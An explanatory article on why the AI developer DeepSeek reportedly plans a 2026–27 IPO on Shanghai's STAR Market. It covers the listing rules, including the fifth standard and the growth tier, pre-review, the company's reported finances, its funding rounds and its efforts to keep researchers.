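# Why DeepSeek chose Shanghai's STAR Market for its planned IPO

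## What has DeepSeek planned, and what is the STAR Market?

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, that develops large language models, the systems that run chatbots and coding assistants. In 2026 it began preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. On 9 September Reuters reported that DeepSeek had engaged CITIC Securities, one of China's largest securities firms, to prepare a listing on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for science and technology companies. DeepSeek has not publicly explained this choice, so any account of its reasons is an inference from the listing rules, the company's circumstances and the alternatives it had.

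DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, came to AI from finance. He runs High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund, which funded DeepSeek from its start in 2023 until early 2026, when the company began looking for outside investors, according to AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek hires dealmaker as CFO ahead of possible IPO* (2026), a republished Reuters story. DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, when it released low-cost models that made investors doubt American claims about how much money advanced AI requires. The company is still small. It had about 300 employees in September 2026 and was advertising some 150 new posts, according to 东方财富网's *消息人士：DeepSeek已启动科创板上市筹备 正大量招人* (2026), a 21st Century Business Herald article on the financial site Eastmoney.

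### The STAR Market

In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the public and lists them on an exchange. The money from newly issued shares goes to the company. In return, the company must publish audited accounts, disclose its risks and ownership, and keep reporting for as long as its shares trade. Earlier investors can eventually sell their shares on the exchange.

Mainland China has exchanges in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing. The Shanghai Stock Exchange (SSE) runs two boards for company shares: an older main board, and the STAR Market, which Xi Jinping announced in November 2018 and which opened on 22 July 2019 with 25 companies. The government wanted to steer savings into fields such as semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced equipment, where Chinese companies depended on foreign suppliers. It also wanted to stop losing its best technology companies to other exchanges.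 Tencent had listed in Hong Kong, and Alibaba and Baidu in New York, so most mainland savers could not buy their shares. Mainland rules at the time made it hard for young technology companies to list. They required a record of profits, and the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), the national regulator, judged each offering on its merits and in practice held down the price.

The STAR Market offered entry routes with no profit test and introduced a registration system, in which the exchange checks whether a company meets the listing conditions and has disclosed enough, while investors decide what the shares are worth. The CSRC extended the registration system to every mainland board in February 2023, but the STAR Market's entry conditions still set it apart. The main board is meant for large, established businesses, and an ordinary mainland company can join it only if it made a profit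 in its latest financial year. DeepSeek reportedly lost 715 million yuan (about $107 million) in the first seven months of 2026. Unless it makes a full-year profit, the STAR Market is the only one of Shanghai's two boards open to it.

To trade on the STAR Market, an individual needs two years' trading experience and an average of at least 500,000 yuan (about $75,000) in securities and fund accounts over the previous 20 trading days. The main board has no such threshold. Smaller savers can still invest through funds, and some foreign institutions can buy eligible STAR Market shares through the trading link with Hong Kong. After its first five trading days, which have no price limits, a STAR Market share can rise or fall by up to 20% a day, compared with 10% for an ordinary main-board share. The SSE designed the STAR Market for companies that are hard to value, and it uses the entry threshold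 to keep out the investors least able to bear a loss.

### How a company lists in Shanghai

A company goes through seven stages to list on the STAR Market. The SSE conducts most of the review, and the CSRC makes the final decision.

1. The company hires a securities firm, with accountants and lawyers alongside. The firm carries out due diligence: it checks the accounts, contracts, ownership and legal disputes for itself. An ordinary limited company must also convert into a joint-stock company, because only a joint-stock company may offer shares to the public.

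2. Tutoring follows. The securities firm registers the engagement with the CSRC's local office, which for a Hangzhou company is the Zhejiang office. It then trains the directors, senior managers and main shareholders in their legal duties and repairs weaknesses in governance and accounting. Tutoring ordinarily takes at least three months and ends with an inspection by the local office.

3. The firm, now acting as sponsor, submits the application to the SSE. The file contains a prospectus, audited accounts and legal opinions. Normally the SSE publishes the prospectus once it accepts the file. Under a pilot begun in 2025, known as pre-review, it examines selected technology companies' applications before they become public.

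4. The SSE sends written questions, the first of them within 20 working days of accepting the file. The company and its advisers answer in writing, and several rounds are common. This is where a company has to account for awkward matters such as an unusual ownership structure.

5. The SSE's listing committee, a panel of specialists from inside and outside the exchange, considers the reviewers' report and decides whether the company meets the conditions.

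6. The CSRC then has 20 working days to register the offering or refuse it. A registration lasts one year, so the company has some freedom over when to sell.

7. The company and its underwriters ask institutional investors what they would pay, set a price and sell the shares. Individuals apply online, and a lottery allots the shares if there are too many applicants. Trading begins soon afterwards.

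The SSE's rules give the exchange and the CSRC three months in total for their part of the work. The time the company spends preparing its answers doesn't count toward that limit, so the process usually takes longer.

CITIC Securities would normally serve in turn as tutor, sponsor and underwriter. Sponsoring carries the most risk. Under China's Securities Law, a sponsor shares liability for false statements in a prospectus unless it can prove it was not at fault, so it has a strong reason to be thorough during tutoring. On the STAR Market, the sponsor's corporate group must also buy between 2% and 5% of the new shares, up to a cap in yuan, and hold them for two years.

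CITIC already has an indirect stake in DeepSeek. 杨 (2026), in the STAR Market Daily article *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, checked the company register after DeepSeek's second funding round and found that the new outside investors had put their money into a partnership that holds DeepSeek shares. CITIC Securities' investment arm had supplied 7.65% of that partnership's capital. DeepSeek's registered capital grew by about 21% in the round, so even if all of the increase went to the partnership, CITIC indirectly holds only about 1.3% of the company. The CSRC's rules allow a sponsor to hold shares in its client, but the sponsor must review and disclose the conflict of interest. A prospectus would therefore have to address CITIC's stake, though one this small is unlikely to prevent CITIC from sponsoring the IPO.

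### The record since July 2026

News of the plan first came out in mid-July, about a month after the CSRC's chairman, Wu Qing, announced that AI companies would be able to use a STAR Market listing route that has no profit test. Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek had begun preparing a mainland IPO, might file as early as 2026 and was aiming for a debut in 2027. TechNode's *DeepSeek may file mainland IPO application this year* (2026), which summarises the Bloomberg story, adds that the company was talking to accountants and bankers and that the timetable could change. A day later, Li's *DeepSeek eyes US$70 billion valuation and Shanghai IPO* (2026), published in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, named Shanghai as a possible listing location.

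*DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙*, a 15 July commentary on the business site TMTPost (钛媒体), gives more of the early timetable, again from foreign press reports. DeepSeek planned to finish its financial statements by the end of December and apply in late 2026 or early 2027, depending on when the statements were ready. An investment banker later suggested to the 21st Century Business Herald that DeepSeek might want a complete financial year in its prospectus, because this would support its valuation better than the annualised revenue figures AI companies often quote. If that year is 2026, the auditors cannot finish before 2027.

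Reuters reported on 9 September that the board was the STAR Market and the securities firm was CITIC. Its two anonymous sources said DeepSeek aimed to begin the IPO process in 2026, but that the date, amount and target valuation were undecided. Neither DeepSeek nor CITIC immediately responded to Reuters' questions, and Reuters did not explain why DeepSeek chose the STAR Market.

Chinese reporters followed up the same day, and their accounts put the plan at an earlier stage than "engaged" might suggest. A source confirmed the news to the 21st Century Business Herald but said that CITIC had only started due diligence and the two sides had not yet signed a formal tutoring agreement, as 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调，尚未签订正式的上市辅导协议* (2026) reports. The technology news channel of Tencent, a large investor in DeepSeek, described a less settled arrangement. In 腾讯科技's *DeepSeek科创板IPO加速，中信或为辅导机构*,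 people familiar with the matter say DeepSeek had been in contact with several leading securities firms about tutoring, including CITIC. CITIC did not respond to the channel. The accounts are compatible if CITIC was the clear favourite and already at work without a signed contract. Its later investment in DeepSeek makes that reading more likely but does not prove that CITIC has the mandate.

The same Tencent article also goes further than the Reuters report. It cites the two unnamed sources as saying that DeepSeek might formally submit its application within the year. Reuters had written only that the company aimed to "begin the IPO process", and registering for tutoring would count as that.

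The tutoring period lasts three months. On 10 September the 21st Century Business Herald pointed out that DeepSeek would therefore have to register for tutoring that month to apply before the end of the year. Its reporter found no registration on the website of the CSRC's Zhejiang office.

In mid-September, two people told Reuters that DeepSeek planned to hire Yan Wentao as its first chief financial officer. Yan was a partner at GL Ventures, the venture-capital arm of the investment firm Hillhouse, and had invested in MiniMax, a rival AI developer that went public in Hong Kong earlier in 2026. Hillhouse is not an investor in DeepSeek. DeepSeek could manage without a finance chief while it relied on its founder's money, but a company about to publish accounts and answer an exchange's questions needs someone in charge of its financial controls and disclosures. That would be true wherever DeepSeek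 listed, so the planned hire is not evidence for Shanghai in particular. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to questions about the hire either.

On 22 October, The Wall Street Journal, again citing people familiar with the matter, reported that DeepSeek had closed a $15 billion funding round and was speeding up preparations for a possible Shanghai listing in early 2027. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) summarizes the report. In mid-November, 杨 still described the listing as in preparation, with a start planned before the end of the year.

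Almost all of this comes from unnamed sources, and several of the articles repeat one another. The Reuters story and the 21st Century Business Herald's confirmation are the best evidence for CITIC's involvement, because the Herald had its own source. The choice of Shanghai is also fairly certain, since no report after July points to another venue. The dates are less certain because they differ between reports and the sources called them provisional.

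The company register, the only public record in the story, suggests that much of the formal work is still to come. On 24 November DeepSeek's operating company recorded a change of investors, filed its articles of association and added telecommunications services and foreign trade to its permitted business. *DeepSeek关联公司新增增值电信业务* (2026), a report on those entries by the technology site IT之家 (IT Home), gives the company's full name. The name still ends in the Chinese words for an ordinary limited company, so the conversion into a joint-stock company had apparently not happened yet.

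As of 5 December 2026, there was no public report that DeepSeek had registered for tutoring or applied to the SSE. It may have done either, since a registration in the few days before that date might have gone unnoticed, and pre-review could keep an application from public view for a time. But tutoring comes before the application, and the CSRC normally publishes tutoring registrations, which the financial press would be watching for with a company this well known.

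If DeepSeek had not registered by that date, the usual three months of tutoring would delay its application until March 2027 at the earliest. The SSE would then have to question the company, and the CSRC would have to make its decision. Trading could begin "early" in 2027 only if the authorities shortened the tutoring or handled the application unusually fast, so Bloomberg's looser target of a debut some time in 2027 fits the rules better. DeepSeek could still register for tutoring before the end of 2026, and that alone would confirm what the sources told Reuters in September.

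## Why does DeepSeek want public investors' money?

In 2024, when High-Flyer was still funding DeepSeek, Liang told an interviewer that the company had no plans to raise money in the near term, according to *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026), an article on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅). In 2026, he raised about 156 billion yuan ($23 billion) in two private rounds.

The first round closed in June and raised about 51 billion yuan, including 20 billion from Liang. It valued DeepSeek at more than 350 billion yuan, a figure that Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) takes from the regulatory filing of a luggage maker with an indirect stake. The second round, in October, raised 105.5 billion yuan from nearly 30 investors at a valuation of about 615.5 billion, according to 金融界's *曝DeepSeek第二轮融资1055亿元* (2026).

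Press accounts differ on what changed Liang's mind. CNBC reported, according to 虎嗅, that DeepSeek decided to open up to investors after losing several of its main researchers. The Information reported in June that Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic, had alarmed DeepSeek and prompted the fundraising. Both may be right, since keeping up with a stronger rival takes people as well as computers. In September, Reuters listed computing infrastructure, model development and staff as the uses for new capital.

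### Spending and revenue

The fullest figures on DeepSeek's finances come from The Information's *DeepSeek's Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*, published in late August, which cites two people with knowledge of the company's financial data. DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment and has published no accounts to check the numbers against. 张's *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*, written for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, relays The Information's figures in detail.

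| | All of 2025 | January to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | roughly 47 million yuan (implied) | 475 million yuan |
| Net loss | 935 million yuan | 715 million yuan |
| Spending on AI infrastructure | 1.2 billion yuan | 11 billion yuan |

DeepSeek's infrastructure spending, which covers renting servers with AI chips and buying chips and other computing equipment, rose from about 100 million yuan a month in 2025 to almost 1.6 billion a month in 2026. Its average monthly loss grew from about 78 million yuan to 102 million. 张 describes the loss as narrowing, but that compares the total for seven months of 2026 with the total for all of 2025.

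The August article puts DeepSeek's revenue from January to July at 475 million yuan, or $70.7 million. In July, The Information had put its annualized revenue at between $400 million and $500 million. The two figures are easy to confuse because the numbers look similar, but they are in different currencies. Annualized revenue is also a rate, calculated by scaling the sales of a recent period, often one month, up to a year. A rate of $400 million a year means about $33 million a month, almost half of DeepSeek's revenue for the whole seven months.

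The two reports are therefore consistent only if sales rose very steeply around the middle of the year, or if the July figure included more than accounting revenue, such as customers' advance payments. A steep rise is plausible, since Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates annualized revenue was only $12 million at the end of 2025.

Sales have grown since. In August DeepSeek raised the prices of its V4 models, in some cases to more than four times what they had been, according to Fortune's *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026). Sacra estimates that annualized revenue reached $1 billion in September. That is about 6.7 billion yuan, only about a third of what DeepSeek was spending on infrastructure between January and July.

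DeepSeek does not appear to lose money on its paying customers. Most of its revenue comes from its API, the connection through which other companies' software uses its models for a fee. According to *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026), a report on the technology site Zhidongxi (智东西), the API had a gross margin of 82.9%, so about 17 fen of each yuan went on the direct cost of the service. The free chat app, which carries no advertising, may explain why the company's overall gross margin was only 44.6%. DeepSeek needs outside capital mainly for research and more computers, and much less to cover the cost of serving its customers.

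### Why the loss is so much smaller than the spending

凤凰网科技's *消息称DeepSeek前7个月营收约4.75亿元，算力花了110亿元* (2026) warns against subtracting DeepSeek's 475 million yuan in revenue from its 11 billion yuan in infrastructure spending and concluding that it lost more than 10 billion. The spending figure counts cash when it leaves the company, but accountants calculate a loss by setting each period's costs against its revenue, and they spread the cost of equipment over the years in which the company uses it. This yearly charge is called depreciation.

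Suppose a company pays 10 billion yuan for servers, starts using them at the beginning of May and expects them to last five years and then be worth nothing. Its cash falls by 10 billion yuan at once, but its accounts spread the cost over 60 months, at about 167 million yuan a month. By the end of July the servers have added only 500 million yuan to its loss. In the following years they add 2 billion yuan annually, even if the company buys nothing more. If the company rents servers short-term instead, it records all of the rent as a cost in the months it uses them.

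DeepSeek reported revenue of 475 million yuan and a loss of 715 million, which implies total costs of about 1.2 billion, including wages and electricity as well as computing. Unless it had large income from elsewhere, such as subsidies or investment gains, at least 9.8 billion of the 11 billion yuan it had spent had not yet been recorded as a cost. Most of that was probably equipment, or advance payments for equipment that suppliers had not yet delivered. Spread over a five-year life, it would add almost 2 billion yuan a year to DeepSeek's costs, much of it after the planned listing.

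This means that comparing losses alone flatters DeepSeek against its listed rivals. MiniMax lost about $358 million on revenue of $116.6 million in the first half of 2026, according to Caixin's *MiniMax's Revenue Jumps 280% as Business Customers Drive Growth* (2026). CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026) reported that Zhipu, another Chinese developer listed in Hong Kong, lost 4.72 billion yuan on revenue of 724 million yuan in 2025. DeepSeek has a reputation for thrift, and its reported loss of about $107 million in seven months is far smaller, but it needed about 15 times that amount in cash.

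### Keeping the researchers

The other motive is to keep its staff. One of Reuters' sources said Liang hopes the IPO proceeds will help DeepSeek offer stronger incentives to its main employees and researchers, after it lost people to better-funded rivals including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the electronics maker Xiaomi.

Few researchers have left DeepSeek, but those who did were senior. Its technical report on the V4 models, published in late April, marked 10 of nearly 300 authors as having left, according to 虎嗅. Guo Daya, a core researcher on R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous, left in March and joined ByteDance. Wang Bingxuan, a main author of DeepSeek's first large language model, went to Tencent. Luo Fuli, who worked on V3, had already moved to Xiaomi to lead its model team. 金融界 puts Luo's pay at Xiaomi at around 10 million yuan a year and Guo's total package at ByteDance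 at close to 100 million yuan, but neither company has confirmed these figures.

DeepSeek had given its employees share options, but until June 2026 nobody could say what these were worth. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed in advance. If the fixed price is 10 yuan, using the option brings a gain of 40 yuan when the share is worth 50, but nothing when it is worth 8. Employees of a listed company can look up the share price, but if a company has never sold a share to an outsider, its employees have to guess, and they can't easily turn any gain into cash. Their options are therefore much harder to value than a large cash offer from a rival.

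Zhipu, a competitor, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at HK$116.2 a share, and by 22 June the price had reached HK$2,980. That rise made it harder for DeepSeek's researchers to ignore that their own options had no market price.

The June funding round set a price for DeepSeek's shares. The company also set aside new options on 5% of its shares, which Huxiu (虎嗅) values at about 17.5 billion yuan at that price. An equal split among about 300 employees would give each about 58 million yuan, but DeepSeek has not disclosed how it will distribute the options and will presumably keep some for new recruits. Liang reportedly told investors that a stable team was the one interest the company could not compromise on.

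The private rounds had already dealt with part of the problem by giving the options a value and bringing in enough cash for higher salaries. DeepSeek could also use some of that cash to buy shares back from employees, as private companies sometimes do, but a listing would eventually let employees sell to anyone, at a price that DeepSeek does not set. The staff motive therefore explains wanting a public share price better than it explains raising more money, though Reuters' source spoke of the proceeds.

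A public share price can also fall. Zhipu's shares closed at HK$484.8 on 20 October, 84% below their peak. An employee who joined near the peak, with options to buy shares at the market price of the time, would have gained nothing by exercising them at that close.

### Does DeepSeek need the money?

In the commentary *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱* ("DeepSeek, Heading for an IPO, Is Not Short of Money"), 黄 (2026) notes that investors are competing for a limited supply of the company's shares. A Hong Kong family office told the Financial Times that it had been offered a stake through eight channels. Some middlemen charged buyers 6% to 15% or more up front for an indirect share. According to 虎嗅, one investor agreed to pay 5 million yuan for an introduction to Liang, went to Hangzhou three times without meeting him and got the money back.

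The figures support the objection, at least for the next few years. At its early 2026 pace, DeepSeek would spend about 19 billion yuan a year on infrastructure, and the money from the two rounds would last about eight years even with no revenue.

But DeepSeek plans to spend faster. It reportedly intends to build a data center in Inner Mongolia that would draw about a gigawatt of power and hold at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. In September Huawei was asking more than 250,000 yuan per chip, so the chips would cost at least 40 billion yuan, before buildings, networking and power. Liang estimates that four Huawei chips do the work of one from Nvidia, the American market leader, so he has to buy more of them. The Decoder's *DeepSeek needs more cash just weeks after closing its first $7 billion* reported that DeepSeek is also developing its own chip for running finished models.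 If infrastructure spending quadrupled, the money from the private rounds would last about two years.

DeepSeek may run short of chips before it runs short of money. Huawei could at first supply only about 16,000 of the 160,000 chips, according to 虎嗅, so DeepSeek could probably buy all the equipment it can get without an IPO in 2027. Yet it raised the target for its second round from at least 10 billion yuan to about 100 billion, while leaving the valuation before the new money at around 500 billion. DeepSeek would not have sold ten times as many shares at much the same price if it had no use for more capital. Liang seems to expect a long and expensive contest, and to want the money while investors are eager to provide it.

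A listing would make it easier for DeepSeek to raise more money later. Its second funding round took about three months. DeepSeek halted the talks in late July after details of a meeting with investors leaked, restarted them quietly in August and checked who was behind each fund that wanted to take part. A listed company can sell new shares to a much larger group of buyers and use the market price as a starting point. Each new issue on the STAR Market would still need the SSE's review and the CSRC's registration, which would take time.

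The existing investors also need to be able to sell their shares. Venture capital funds have to return money to their own backers, usually within about ten years, and they can do that only by selling. 黄 adds that some investors in DeepSeek had resold their allocations through several layers of holding vehicles, which made the final owners hard to trace. An IPO would require the company to disclose its ownership and follow public rules where it now relies on private agreements, though it would not by itself remove those layers. The investors would still have to wait out their lock-ups, the periods in which they may not sell.

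Liang told first-round investors that he had not founded DeepSeek to list it. He may have meant it, but once he had taken money from funds that must eventually sell their stakes, he could no longer realistically keep the company private for good.

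## How can a company that loses money list on the STAR Market?

Before 2019, a company with DeepSeek's accounts could not have listed anywhere in mainland China. The main boards required a profit in each of the last three financial years, totaling more than 30 million yuan, according to the board comparison in the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Equity Market*. ChiNext, the Shenzhen exchange's board for younger companies, accepted a shorter record but still required a profit.

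A main-board applicant also could not have an accumulated deficit, meaning past losses that later profits had not made up. A company that lost 500 million yuan developing a product and then earned 100 million a year would pass the profit test after three years but need five to clear the deficit. The main board also limited intangible assets, such as patents, to 20% of a company's net assets, which suited factory owners better than software developers.

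These rules helped push technology companies to list abroad. The online retailer JD.com listed on New York's Nasdaq in 2014 after several years of losses, and no mainland board would have accepted it. Profitable companies faced obstacles too. Alibaba was highly profitable when it listed in New York the same year. Many Chinese internet companies had parent companies registered in places such as the Cayman Islands so that foreign funds could invest, and the mainland boards did not accept foreign-registered companies. Some founders also wanted shares with extra votes, which those boards did not allow.

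The STAR Market relaxed all three restrictions. By July 2026 it had 611 companies, and it had admitted 63 that were losing money when they listed, 10 with special share structures and 8 with parent companies registered abroad, according to the China Securities Journal (2026).

### The five listing standards

Rule 2.1.2 of the STAR Market's listing rules sets out five standards for ordinary mainland companies. A company has to meet only one, and it states in its prospectus which one it has chosen. The minimum amounts below come from the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Offering Requirements*, an English summary of the rules.

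| Standard | Expected market value | Profit | Revenue in the latest year | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 billion yuan | Either a profit in each of the last two years, totalling 50 million yuan, or a profit in the latest year | 100 million yuan, but only for a company relying on a single year's profit | None |
| Second | 1.5 billion yuan | None | 200 million yuan | Research spending of at least 15% of revenue over three years |
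| Third | 2 billion yuan | None | 300 million yuan | Net operating cash flow of 100 million yuan over three years |
| Fourth | 3 billion yuan | None | 300 million yuan | None |
| Fifth | 4 billion yuan | None | None | A business or product that needs state approval, a large market, initial results and a clear technical advantage; a drug company needs approval for a phase II trial of at least one core product |

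Expected market value is the price of a new share multiplied by the number of shares that will exist after the IPO. If a company will have 500 million shares and sells new ones at 20 yuan, its expected market value is 10 billion yuan. The sponsor estimates it when the company applies, often from the price in a recent private funding round. If investors' offers later value the company below the required minimum, the company must suspend the sale.

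Only the first standard requires a profit. The second allows a loss if the company has some sales and spends heavily on research. The third is for companies that report a loss but take in more cash than they spend running the business. This can happen when a company is still recording depreciation on expensive equipment it bought in earlier years. The fourth requires only larger sales and a higher market value.

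The fifth listing standard has no financial minimum apart from market value. The SSE calls its approach "market value + R&D", according to Global Times' *China's top securities regulator to expand support for IPOs in AI field* (2026). Instead of sales, the company has to show that its technology has produced results and that many people will want to buy it.

Across the last four standards, the required market value rises as the financial tests become easier, because a company with weak accounts is expected to have stronger support from investors. But market value partly reflects enthusiasm, and a young company in a fashionable field can be valued highly for a while even if little in its business justifies it.

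An applicant also has to show that it is the kind of technology company the board exists for. In April 2024 the China Securities Regulatory Commission proposed tightening the usual tests in *关于修改《科创属性评价指引（试行）》的决定（征求意见稿）* (2024). A company would need at least 10% of its staff in research, seven invention patents used in its main business, and research spending of either 5% of revenue or 80 million yuan over three years. It would also need revenue growth averaging 25% a year, or 300 million yuan of revenue in the latest year. The draft exempted applicants under the fifth standard from the revenue test, since they might have no revenue. Software companies did not need the patents but had to spend at least 10% of their revenue on research.

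### How the fifth standard reached AI

Drug developers were the first to use the fifth standard. *四年昂首阔步 科创板打造资本市场高质量发展引擎* (黄, 2023) reports that by July 2023 the STAR Market had admitted 52 loss-making companies, 20 of them under this standard. All 20 were biopharmaceutical companies.

The standard suited drug developers because a new drug goes through a fixed series of trials and needs official permission along the way. Approval for a phase II trial, which tests whether the drug appears to work in patients, gave the SSE's reviewers evidence of progress from outside the company. The reviewers had no equivalent evidence for a rocket or a language model.

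Listings under the fifth standard then stopped. The number of companies admitted under it was still 20 in June 2025, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Answers Reporters' Questions on the Release of Supporting Business Rules* (2025). An AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's *China’s STAR Market Clears First Unprofitable IPO Since Fifth Standard Revival* (2025) dates the halt to June 2023, when the drug developer Zhixiang Jintai listed, and attributes it to scrutiny of unprofitable companies' IPOs. In August 2023 the CSRC also announced that it would slow IPOs generally to support a weak share market.

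The fifth standard stayed in the rulebook throughout those two years, but a company could meet its conditions and still have no realistic chance of listing. This gives DeepSeek a reason to apply while the authorities are favourable, because they could close the route again without changing the rule.

The CSRC reopened the fifth standard on 18 June 2025, when Wu Qing announced a package of reforms at the Lujiazui Forum, an annual financial conference in Shanghai. The package also created the growth tier and extended the fifth standard to AI, commercial space and low-altitude aviation, a field that includes drones and small electric aircraft.

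Two weeks later the SSE's listing committee approved Heyuan Biotech, a Wuhan company that makes human proteins for medical use. Heyuan had revenue of only 25.2 million yuan in 2024 and was losing more than 100 million yuan a year, but its main product had completed phase III trials, the last stage before a drug's approval. Its shares began trading on 28 October 2025, alongside those of another drug developer and a semiconductor materials company (潘 and 刘, 2025, *科创板科创成长层首批新注册企业上市*).

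Companies outside medicine were interested too. Volant Aerotech, which develops electric aircraft, told the China Securities Journal (2025) that it was discussing an IPO with securities firms and regulators. But the 2025 reform had only named the new fields, and applicants still needed to know what would count as "initial results" in an industry without clinical trials. The SSE therefore wrote separate guidance for each industry. It published the guideline for commercial rocket companies in December (Shanghai Stock Exchange, 2025).

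AI companies waited until 17 June 2026, when Wu announced support for listings by developers of large models at the Lujiazui Forum and the SSE published Guideline No. 10. Among other things, the guideline requires a developer to have at least one model already in large-scale use. The SSE also opened the STAR Market further that day to several other fields, including quantum technology, fusion energy and brain-computer interfaces, according to Shen (2026), in *Shanghai charts IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US*.

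The SSE gave its reasons in its drafting notes on the guideline, *《上海证券交易所发行上市审核规则适用指引第10号——人工智能大模型企业适用科创板第五套上市标准》起草说明*. Model developers have to keep spending on research, computing power and specialist staff. They do not yet sell on a large scale but have broad commercial prospects, so the SSE considered that on the whole they fit the fifth standard. The notes also cite the national five-year plan published in March 2026, which calls for developing both general and industry-specific models.

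When news of DeepSeek's plan came out in July 2026, the fifth standard had admitted 24 companies. According to the Securities Times report *科创板公司去年净利润预计同比增长近三成* (张, 2026), 23 biomedical companies had already been admitted by March, so at most one of the 24 came from another field.

Of the 63 loss-making companies that the STAR Market had admitted by July 2026, at least 39 listed by a route other than the fifth standard, in most cases under a standard that sets a minimum revenue. A developer that already has substantial sales may therefore have a choice of routes.

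### The growth tier

Every company that lists on the STAR Market at a loss now goes into the growth tier, whichever listing standard it used. Shares in the tier trade alongside the others on the STAR Market, not on a separate board. The SSE issued the final rules on 13 July 2025. They added to the tier 32 companies that were already listed and had not made a profit since listing, according to Global Times' *SSE releases guidelines on setting up of a sci-tech growth tier* (2025).

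A company counts as unprofitable if it made a loss in its last full financial year before listing. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's June 2025 draft, *上海证券交易所科创板上市公司自律监管指引第5号*, used the lower of audited net profit as reported and audited net profit without one-off gains and losses. A one-off gain, such as from selling a building, would therefore not keep a company out of the tier for unprofitable companies. DeepSeek would enter that tier unless it made a profit in its last full year before listing.

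The letter "U", for unprofitable, follows the short name of each share in the tier, so investors see it whenever they look up the price. Before first trading the shares of a newly admitted company, an investor must sign a statement acknowledging the special risks, in addition to meeting the STAR Market's ordinary requirements for experience and assets. Shares of the 32 older companies also carry the "U", but investors can buy them without signing the statement.

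The company also has extra duties. Under the draft, it had to put a prominent warning about its losses on the first page of its annual report. Inside, it had to explain why it was not yet profitable and how this affected its cash flow, research and ability to attract and keep staff. It had to promptly disclose anything that seriously damaged its technology or its prospects of making money. The sponsor, which continues to supervise the company after the IPO, had to give its own view of these risks.

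Companies that entered after the reform leave the tier when they meet the first listing standard. The other 32 need only record their first annual profit since listing. The Shanghai Stock Exchange set the stricter requirement to encourage new companies to develop their technology and expand their markets faster, according to its notes on the final rules, *《上海证券交易所科创板上市公司自律监管指引第5号——科创成长层》起草说明*.

The difference matters mostly to small companies. Suppose a new company that develops drugs has annual revenue of 60 million yuan and a profit of 10 million. It stays in the tier, because one profitable year is enough to leave only if revenue is at least 100 million yuan. An older company with the same results would leave. A large AI developer would easily exceed 100 million yuan in revenue, so it could also leave after one profitable year.

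Some companies leave the tier. In March 2026, 张 found that six of the 39 companies then in it, including the AI chip designer Cambricon and the cancer drug company BeiGene, expected to lose the "U" after publishing their annual reports.

### Pre-review

A technology company's prospectus describes its core technology and names its main technical staff and its largest suppliers and customers. In an ordinary application, competitors can study the prospectus for months while the company answers the SSE's questions. If the company then withdraws, it has disclosed this information without raising any money.

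Pre-review postpones publication. The Shanghai Stock Exchange (SSE) took the idea from overseas markets, according to its *《上海证券交易所发行上市审核规则适用指引第7号——预先审阅（征求意见稿）》起草说明*. Its draft rules of June 2025, *上海证券交易所发行上市审核规则适用指引第7号*, set out how pre-review works.

The company applies through its sponsor and submits the same documents as for a formal application. It must explain how disclosing its technology or listing plans early could seriously harm the business, and the sponsor must check this explanation. The SSE's reviewers question the company as they would in a normal review, but everyone involved must keep the documents and the process confidential. The SSE then gives the company its comments, and the company decides whether to apply formally.

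If the company does apply, the SSE publishes the prospectus when it accepts the formal application, along with the company's answers from the pre-review, which were confidential until then. The company also gives the SSE a list of everything it has changed since the pre-review. If it has updated the file properly and nothing important has happened in the meantime, the SSE may skip further questions, which can make the public part of the review much shorter. The SSE's comments do not bind it to approve the application.

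CXMT, a memory chip maker, was the first company to go through pre-review. DeepSeek has similar reasons to want it. DeepSeek's prospectus would show ByteDance and Xiaomi which technical staff the company considers most important, only months after both hired researchers from it. The prospectus might also show where DeepSeek gets its chips, which would interest American officials who restrict chip exports to China. The press has already revealed the listing plan, so DeepSeek would have to base its request for pre-review on protecting its technical and business information.

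A company needs an exemption separate from pre-review to permanently withhold information that belongs in its prospectus. The SSE can grant one for state secrets and for commercial secrets whose publication would seriously damage the business.

The Shenzhen Stock Exchange's *深圳证券交易所股票发行上市审核业务指引第9号* (2026) introduced a very similar procedure for ChiNext in April 2026, three months before the first reports of DeepSeek's plan, so the STAR Market's procedure isn't a reason to prefer Shanghai to Shenzhen either.

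### The argument over investor protection

The argument for admitting loss-making companies is that a developer pays for researchers and computers before it has a model to sell, and usually starts on the next model before the current one has earned back its cost. A growing company can therefore report losses for years even if each model eventually pays for itself. Peng Zhaohui, a deputy head of investment banking at Ping An Securities, told 昝 (2026), in *深化资本市场改革 以制度包容赋能新质生产力发展*, that large-model companies spend heavily on research and become profitable late, so a listing test built around profit does not suit how they grow. Li Qiusuo, a strategist at the investment bank CICC, added that China had few listed AI companies for mainland investors to buy, despite its strength in the field.

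Both work for firms that earn fees from IPOs, so their support is not surprising. The SSE's figures are more useful. Of the 54 loss-making companies it had admitted by June 2025, 22 had since made a profit, and 26 had revenue above 1 billion yuan in 2024. Of the 20 drug developers that listed under the fifth standard, 19 had brought a core product to market. Together, the 54 companies had invested about 164 billion yuan in research.

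These results suggest that the SSE mostly admitted real businesses. They do not show whether public investors made money, because the SSE did not report investors' returns. A company can bring a drug to market and still be a poor investment for people who paid too much for its shares. The authorities had also chosen these companies carefully, so the companies' record may not predict what would happen if many more were admitted.

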